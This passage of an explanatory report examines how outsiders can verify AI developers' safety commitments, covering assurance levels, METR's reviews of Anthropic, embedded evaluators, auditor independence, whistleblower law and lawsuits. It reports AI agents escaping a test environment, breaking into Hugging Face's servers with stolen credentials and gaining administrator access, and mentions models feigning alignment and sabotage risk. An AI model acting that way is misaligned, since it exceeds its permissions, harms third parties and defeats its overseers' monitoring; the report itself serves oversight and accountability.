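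They want auditors to consider the whole company because an accurate test of one part can mislead people about the rest. A released model might refuse every dangerous request in testing while engineers use a copy with no filters on a system that nobody monitors. The test result would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the company was safe.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's access and methods justify. At the lower levels, auditors accept more of the company's claims without checking them.

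| Level | What auditors see | Time | Could the company deceive them? | What they could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public material, with heavy reliance on what the company tells them | A fixed period | Yes | Properties of a particular system, such as how often its filters fail under attack |
| AAL-2 | More non-public material and less reliance on the company's statements | Longer | Yes, with more effort | Claims about the company as a whole, such as whether its monitoring covers internal use |
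| AAL-3 | Enough to check many more claims directly, across all relevant systems and processes | Longer again | Only with great difficulty | The same claims, with subtle errors much more likely to come to light |
| AAL-4 | Enough to take almost nothing on trust | Continuous | No, on anything that matters | That the company has not hidden anything important |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI generally. The most advanced developers, they argue, should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet possible, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and pilots to make them feasible.

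So no auditor can currently rule out determined deception by the company. A favourable audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 means roughly that the company's claim is true if the company was broadly honest with the auditor. That is still much better evidence than a company blog post. Most broken promises probably involve confusion, haste or wishful thinking rather than fraud, and an auditor who reads the files has a decent chance of finding these problems.

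An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. If an auditor approved a model partly because of a particular filter, the approval would end when the company replaced the filter. They would combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring of what changes quickly.

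The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now evaluate AI companies from the inside. These staff know the practical problems better than almost anyone. But their organisations would grow if companies adopted the proposal, which is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit whose request for files helped uncover Anthropic's January break-in, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models, and the series shows how outside review has developed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that the risk of either model sabotaging people's work in a way that led to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the full and redacted drafts, so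 METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment, but distinguished this kind of review, in which an outsider critiques the developer's case, from one in which the outsider builds the case independently.

Anthropic shared an unredacted sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 3 March 2026. METR (2026) reviewed it and found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. The main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment testing was. An insensitive test would often miss a model with bad intentions, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the model's intentions were good.

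A third review, dated 8 May, covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses each major claim in three ways:

- Does Anthropic explain the evidence clearly, or would a little more information remove an ambiguity?
- Does the reasoning support the claim, with a fair account of how strong the evidence is?
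- Does METR believe that the evidence in the report strongly supports the claim?

It is useful to judge a report's clarity separately from its reasoning, because a clear report can be badly argued. METR published its original review alongside the updated one, with an appendix explaining how they differ, and METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update anticipated. Readers can therefore see what the reviewer thought before the company responded. Financial auditors don't normally publish their first drafts, but it would be good if AI auditors continued to publish theirs.

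The same review has a significant gap because METR did not assess whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave some non-public evidence out of the report. METR had seen part of that evidence through other work with the company. A company can influence the verdict by choosing which evidence goes into a report, even if it presents that evidence honestly.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would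 have been more informative than "less than two".

The small difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research also involves a doubling, of the overall rate of AI progress, so people outside the company had good reason to care whether the figure was above or below two. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but gave a more reassuring impression than the private report did, and only someone who had read both could have noticed this.

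METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses risks from the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. In October 2026, METR reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring with deep access and found gaps that outsiders had not known about.

### Government testing before release

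The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues cite this work as evidence that outside assessment helps, because the two organizations found safety issues that developers fixed before releasing the models.

Unlike a private auditor, a government institute doesn't need the developer's fees and can draw on officials who know classified details about weapons or state hackers. But it depends on the developer for early access, as the British institute found in 2024, when three of four companies had not yet provided it.

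Pre-release tests can confirm that a company let an outsider test its model, which is one of the White House and Bletchley promises. They can also confirm that a particular weakness existed and, if the institute tests again, that the fix works. They can't confirm that a company protects its model weights or that its safety team can overrule its product managers, because checking those requires examining the company itself.

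### Evaluators in the building

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the alignment of its models and training methods. He committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what others did. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedding evaluators is useful because they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it, and talk to staff directly.

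Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Because the evaluators can see how a claim came about, they should be able to catch problems that a reviewer of finished reports would miss. The arrangement looks like an attempt at something close to AAL-2.

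On 12 September, Sam Altman promised "employee level" access at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

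According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

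For its part of the programme, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Its work could reveal a great deal about the run but leave the rest of the company unexamined.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He accepts that it plausibly meets OpenAI's obligations under the Accord. Both judgements seem fair, since the Accord doesn't specify what an auditor or evaluator must see.

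### A worked example: did Anthropic delay its next model?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said the main reasons were to improve security for the model's weights and to improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

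Outsiders can confirm almost none of this. They could notice if a new model appeared suspiciously soon, but that would take months and prove little. An auditor with inside access could look at the following.

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plans written before the decision | Whether Anthropic really meant to start in November, and on what day | Schedules slip all the time, and an over-optimistic date makes an ordinary slip look like restraint |
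| Minutes and messages about the decision | Who decided, when and why | The writers may have expected an auditor to read them, and may have left out a duller reason such as late chips |
| Job logs from the computing clusters | Whether any job large enough for pretraining ran in the period | Anthropic keeps the logs, and staff could split a run into pieces or label it as research |
| Cloud providers' bills and power readings | How much computing Anthropic used, according to someone else's records | Totals don't reveal what the chips were doing |
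| Saved checkpoints and training curves | When the new model's training began | Staff could count the first weeks as a trial, or build on an earlier run under a new name |
| Staff assignments | Whether 100 people changed teams | People can move on paper and keep their old work, or move back in January |
| Interviews with pretraining engineers | What they expected to do in November and what they did instead | Anthropic may suggest whom to interview, and few engineers know the whole plan |

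None of these sources is enough alone, but some can be checked against each other. The most useful pairing is probably the bills and the job logs, which an auditor could compare as accountants compare a company's books with its bank statements. Suppose cloud providers billed Anthropic for 100 million chip-hours in December, and the logs account for 99 million hours of serving customers, small experiments and further training of existing models. The missing million hours might be too few to hide a frontier run. If the logs accounted for only 70 million, the auditor would have good reason to ask how the other 30 million were used.

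The auditor would also need the original start date. Anthropic must have planned to start by 20 November for a delay of six full weeks to end on 1 January. If the plan was 30 November, pretraining should not begin before 11 January. A delay from 30 November to 1 January would still fit the words "from November to January", so someone who checked only the months could pass a delay of less than five weeks.

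A harder problem is that Anthropic could really delay pretraining and still give up very little. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models. If so, it could spend the six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Amodei's statement would be true, and the logs would contain no pretraining. To find out whether Anthropic gave anything up, the auditor would have to establish from the earlier plans whether the company had the chips, data and staff ready to start in November and used them for something less valuable.

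Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic then had. An auditor could check whether anyone had written that standard down before the delay, and whether Anthropic met it before training began in January. This is a better test than the length of the delay, because the standard made no difference if training was going to start in January regardless of the security work.

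METR's team at Anthropic may be able to check some of this, and Amodei had called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". But Anthropic says it can't publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as compute and training information, so the public would probably get a conclusion from METR and few of the numbers behind it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Predictability would also help auditors, because they wouldn't have to reconstruct a slowdown's start date and conditions if the company had published them beforehand.

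### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

Under current arrangements, the developer chooses the auditor and decides how long the auditor can stay. This dependence gives the auditor reasons to be lenient.

Auditors' financial ties to AI developers vary. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it hired in September to evaluate its models, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so a damning report on a leading model might hurt that business. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered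 buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet people who will handle its secrets. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out an inconvenient critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why someone was rejected.

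Rules on publication matter most to the public, and they differ a good deal:

- At Anthropic, METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.
- At OpenAI, Apollo Research will have six people on site for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
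- Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a month. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are ambiguous, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Readers of the final reports should probably start with the passages on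 those limits.

The rule on internal models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so if the pilot uncovered a similar problem, OpenAI's board might be the only group to learn of it.

Some critics think the whole approach is close to worthless. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied.

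*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticizes Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while METR has no similar backing.

Both critics are right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. But finding out what a company did depends more on access and candour than on power, and METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public, including over a sentence that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to leave as it was. The worry about independence is harder to answer, because nobody can see the criticisms that a friendly reviewer held back. Evidence from another industry suggests how large that problem can get.

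### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this system, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new arrangement, while the rest carried on as before.

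Under the new arrangement, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just below the legal standard, which helped the plants most while attracting the least suspicion. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. Plants also cut their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

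Duflo and colleagues assigned plants to the two groups at random, so earlier differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the difference in results. Their experiment is about the best evidence available that how an auditor is hired and paid can change what the auditor reports. AI developers use roughly the system that failed in Gujarat, since the company being audited chooses the auditor and often pays for the audit.

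Particulates have a legal limit and a measuring instrument, so a second technician can show that the first one was wrong. The comparison with AI audits is limited because much of an AI audit consists of judging arguments, and two honest experts could disagree about whether Anthropic's alignment tests are sensitive enough. A second team could still check some parts of the audit by rerunning a sample of the tests or rereading a sample of the logs.

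Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a supply of interchangeable auditors. With six AI companies and perhaps four qualified evaluators, random assignment would have few evaluators to choose from. The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked together, so it doesn't clearly show how much each change contributed. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool might get a much smaller benefit.

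The motives differ as well. Many people at METR and Transluce took their jobs because they worry about AI, and they would be unlikely to fake a result for a fee. But they depend on the companies for access, which may influence them much as a fee might influence others. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer might not be invited to test its next model. An organisation that exists to study frontier models would find that worse than losing a contract. Paying evaluators from a pool wouldn't remove this pressure unless somebody other than the developer also decided who gets access.

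Finally, the plants answered to a state regulator that could punish polluters, which probably helps explain why more honest audits led to cleaner air. AI companies face no comparable regulator, so more honest audits may change their behaviour less.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have reasonable grounds for not giving auditors full access. A full account of a model's safeguards would help someone defeat them, and every additional person with access to model weights is another whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack. Details of training and computing are valuable to rivals. Evaluators also move between employers, and one who works at two competing developers would unintentionally carry knowledge between them.

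Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already handle this, with companies routinely showing sensitive information to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under strict terms. An AI developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site, under a tight confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise material that no outsider should see directly. On-site reading seems more dependable, because an auditor who relies on a summary has to trust whoever built and instructed the summariser.

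These arguments are much stronger reasons to keep information from the public than from auditors. Anthropic more or less accepts this, since it says it lets evaluators see some information because it needs to keep that information from the public. Security could still justify keeping evaluators away from the weights, but it is a poor reason to withhold the minutes of a meeting about whether to release a model.

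OpenAI has also asked outside assessors to allow time for fixing problems before publishing them, according to Constantin's (2026) report on its principles for assessors, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers do the same with software flaws, because announcing an unfixed flaw invites people to exploit it. A fixed period would serve that purpose, with publication at the end whether or not the company has finished. Without a fixed end, the company could block publication for as long as the repair took.

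The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Evaluators have to understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends during training to share its developers' aims. Few people understand this, and many of them have worked for the companies or have friends there. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, which would protect independence but also shrink the pool of candidates. They suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract, so that no single organisation needs every skill. Accenture's and Anthropic's billions might train more people, though it would be unfortunate if one developer set the terms of most of their training.

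If only careful companies agree to deep audits, they bear the expense and embarrassment while less careful companies avoid both. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and it is one reason they want wide participation.

### An auditor of auditors

When it hired Accenture, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A few partial standards exist. Transluce will describe the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. This should make it easier to compare evaluators' access, but AEF-1 doesn't specify how good the audit has to be. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies under audit would help decide what counts as an audit.

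Brundage and colleagues propose a separate nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The board oversees the firms that audit American public companies. An AI version would write standards for auditors, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

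Because the body would be private, it could in theory revise its standards about as fast as the technology changes. This partly answers Dean Ball's objection to having policymakers define the standards. Ball is one of the paper's co-authors, though co-authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Auditors would also have something to fear besides losing a client, because the body could withdraw their accreditation. The repeat measurements in Gujarat had a similar effect on auditors.

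The plan has two weaknesses. The new body would draw on the same small group of experts as the auditors and the developers, so it could share their assumptions. Accreditation would also matter only if companies had to use an accredited auditor, and at present they can hire anyone. Large customers and insurers could insist on one, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in their own purchasing. Amodei has gone further and proposed legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators.

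## What do employees, leaks and lawsuits reveal?

Employees know things that published documents rarely include, such as who asked for more time, what the deadline was, and who overruled the objection. A company's report can truthfully state that it tested a model, but perhaps only the testing team knows that it had to cut the tests short. An OpenAI engineer whose remarks Apollo Research can't publish could still tell the public directly, but might lose their job for it.

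William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, testified to the Senate in September 2024 that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers at the company steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Saunders could say whether OpenAI's controls against insiders worked, whereas the researchers who scored the White House commitments could only check whether companies had described theirs. But he gave no dates, so his testimony doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its July 2023 promise to protect its model weights.

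### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI made it expensive for former employees to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, in an agreement that also forbade them to reveal it existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused and said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

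Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and had his signature on them. Chief executives sign many long documents, so the signature doesn't prove he knew about the provision, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise.

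The silence of people who left OpenAI before then is therefore very weak evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns, except to the very companies" that might be ignoring those concerns, as quoted in The Hill. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

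The signatories asked companies to stop prohibiting criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked them to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company-run hotline doesn't meet the request for a channel to regulators and an independent organisation.

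Members of Congress followed up that summer. In a letter, Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI requires its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and asked whether OpenAI has such policies itself.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left within several months. When Jan Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in a later Fortune article). Departures are weaker evidence than testimony because people also leave for money or a more interesting job, and Leike joined a direct competitor. But as a leader of the Superalignment team, he was in a good position to know whether OpenAI gave the team the computing power it had promised.

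### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) recounts that the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

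In a fairly candid technical account published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several signs, some of them weeks old, that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments (Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

A month later, leaked emails revealed employee warnings that the technical account had not covered. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had written to top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned,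 months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces this part of the report and argues that the board should be liable if it doesn't replace the management.

OpenAI's account is that people failed to notice technical signals before the breach, whereas the emails describe people noticing a weakness in the monitoring and executives deciding that the schedule mattered more. Only the emails' account raises the question of who made the decision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Employees said Altman was not deeply involved.

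The emails are good evidence because the newspaper's reporters saw them directly, and the employees wrote them before anyone knew how things would turn out. But they are a selection, since a company of OpenAI's size presumably gets many internal warnings and reporters hear about the ones that came true. If staff had sent fifty equally urgent emails about dangers that never materialised, ignoring these two would look less reckless. Still, the complaints seem to go back a long way, as Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

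It is also uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented the breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later replayed the incident through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the two employees were asking for the right thing. But the replay was an easy test, because the people who built the monitors already knew what the attack looked like.

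The leak also exposed an omission in OpenAI's reply to Representative Greg Casar. He had written to Altman on 10 August with questions about the incidents, and OpenAI replied on 31 August. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. He and other House Democrats had no reason to ask about the employees' warnings until the newspaper reported them. They then complained that the August reply had not mentioned the warnings.

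### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it independently. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

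In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and write that they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

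| | What the researcher says the company gave as the reason | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. OpenAI told him this verbally and gave no details | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and kept his managers informed |
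| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has not published a point-by-point reply. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and said the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

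More of the company's case came out through the press. OpenAI reportedly suspected that the researchers had passed model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). Constantin reports that the company checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had examined the breach alongside METR. The three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

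Outsiders cannot confirm either account. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many security-minded people use them for everything. Korbak and colleagues write that during the investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the policies as clear. It would also explain how someone could break a rule in good faith. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke rules that OpenAI would have overlooked in people who caused it less trouble. Testing that would require the written policies, the messages, and the records of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things.

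OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold those records, such as the researchers' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked the company to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking, according to press reports in April 2024. He later said that he had written a memo about weak security and had refused to sign the staff letter calling on the board to resign. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz finds that account troubling if it is true and complete, but stresses that it comes from one side.

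The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR. That did not happen, since in November OpenAI announced its pilots with METR and three other organisations. They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up, which is much harder to check because employees stay quiet both when they are frightened and when they are content.

### Whom may an employee tell?

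An employee at a frontier developer in California now has more protection than the signatories of the 2024 letter had. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a whistleblower section. The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| Channel | What it covers | Whom the employee may tell | What it leaves out |
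|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own hotline | Whatever the company chooses | The company | Anyone outside it |
| California's frontier AI law | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | Contractors, staff whose jobs don't involve safety risks, smaller dangers, journalists and outside evaluators |
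| California's general whistleblower law | Suspected violations of any law | Government agencies, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Dangers that break no law |
| The federal bill | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or a manager | Journalists and outside evaluators |

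California's law also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and brief officers and directors every quarter. That should make it harder for an executive to bury a warning. If a company punishes a protected employee, the employee has to show that their disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

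The definitions are narrow. A "catastrophic" risk means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives told the right people, and they probably count as covered staff if assessing such risks was part of their job. But they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring posed a danger on that scale, months before any model had attacked anyone. They might have done better to argue that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, which the law requires it to follow. Neither argument would have protected them for showing the emails to a newspaper, which is how the public found out.

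The law's protections fit the three dismissed researchers even less well. California's list of people whom an employee may tell doesn't include METR or Redwood Research, because they are not government bodies, managers or colleagues. The law protects an employee who takes a serious concern to the attorney general, but apparently not one who discusses it with an auditor the company invited in. This gap will matter more as developers let evaluators into their offices. A legislature could close it by adding accredited auditors to the list.

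The federal bill would also cover contractors and former employees, apply outside California, and stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a danger even if no law prohibited that failure, which addresses the main legal complaint in the 2024 letter. An employee who suffered retaliation could take the case to the Department of Labor and, if it didn't decide in time, to a federal court.

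### What courts can compel

A company chooses what to put in a blog post, and nobody can make it answer a congressman's letter fully. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November 2026, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of endangering the public (AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 times during testing when it lost control of its agents. In September the company had publicly disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The two counts may use different definitions, but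 the gap is large enough to suggest that an official investigation obtained much more than OpenAI volunteered.

The complaint also describes agents getting into foreign government databases of health information and gaining administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while violating its own internal policies. If the state can prove this, the case will provide more conclusive evidence of a broken safety commitment than any study of published documents could.

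These are still allegations, which the state makes "on information and belief". The complaint is written to win the case, so it presents every fact in the light least favourable to OpenAI. It also shows that subpoenas have limits. The attorney general says OpenAI responded to them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

The separate class action over the breach could reveal more if it survives until the two sides exchange documents. The plaintiffs could then ask for the employees' emails and everything the executives wrote in reply. Marcus predicts that the newspaper's report on those emails will be "Exhibit One" in any such case, because a jury may punish a company more severely for a danger it knew about. A settlement would probably keep most of the documents private.

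A lawsuit can make private records public even when the plaintiff loses, as Musk v. OpenAI did. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused the company and Altman of abandoning its original nonprofit mission. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that a jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026. By then the case had made public Brockman's private journal from 2017. In one entry he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they turned it into a company three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal out of context.

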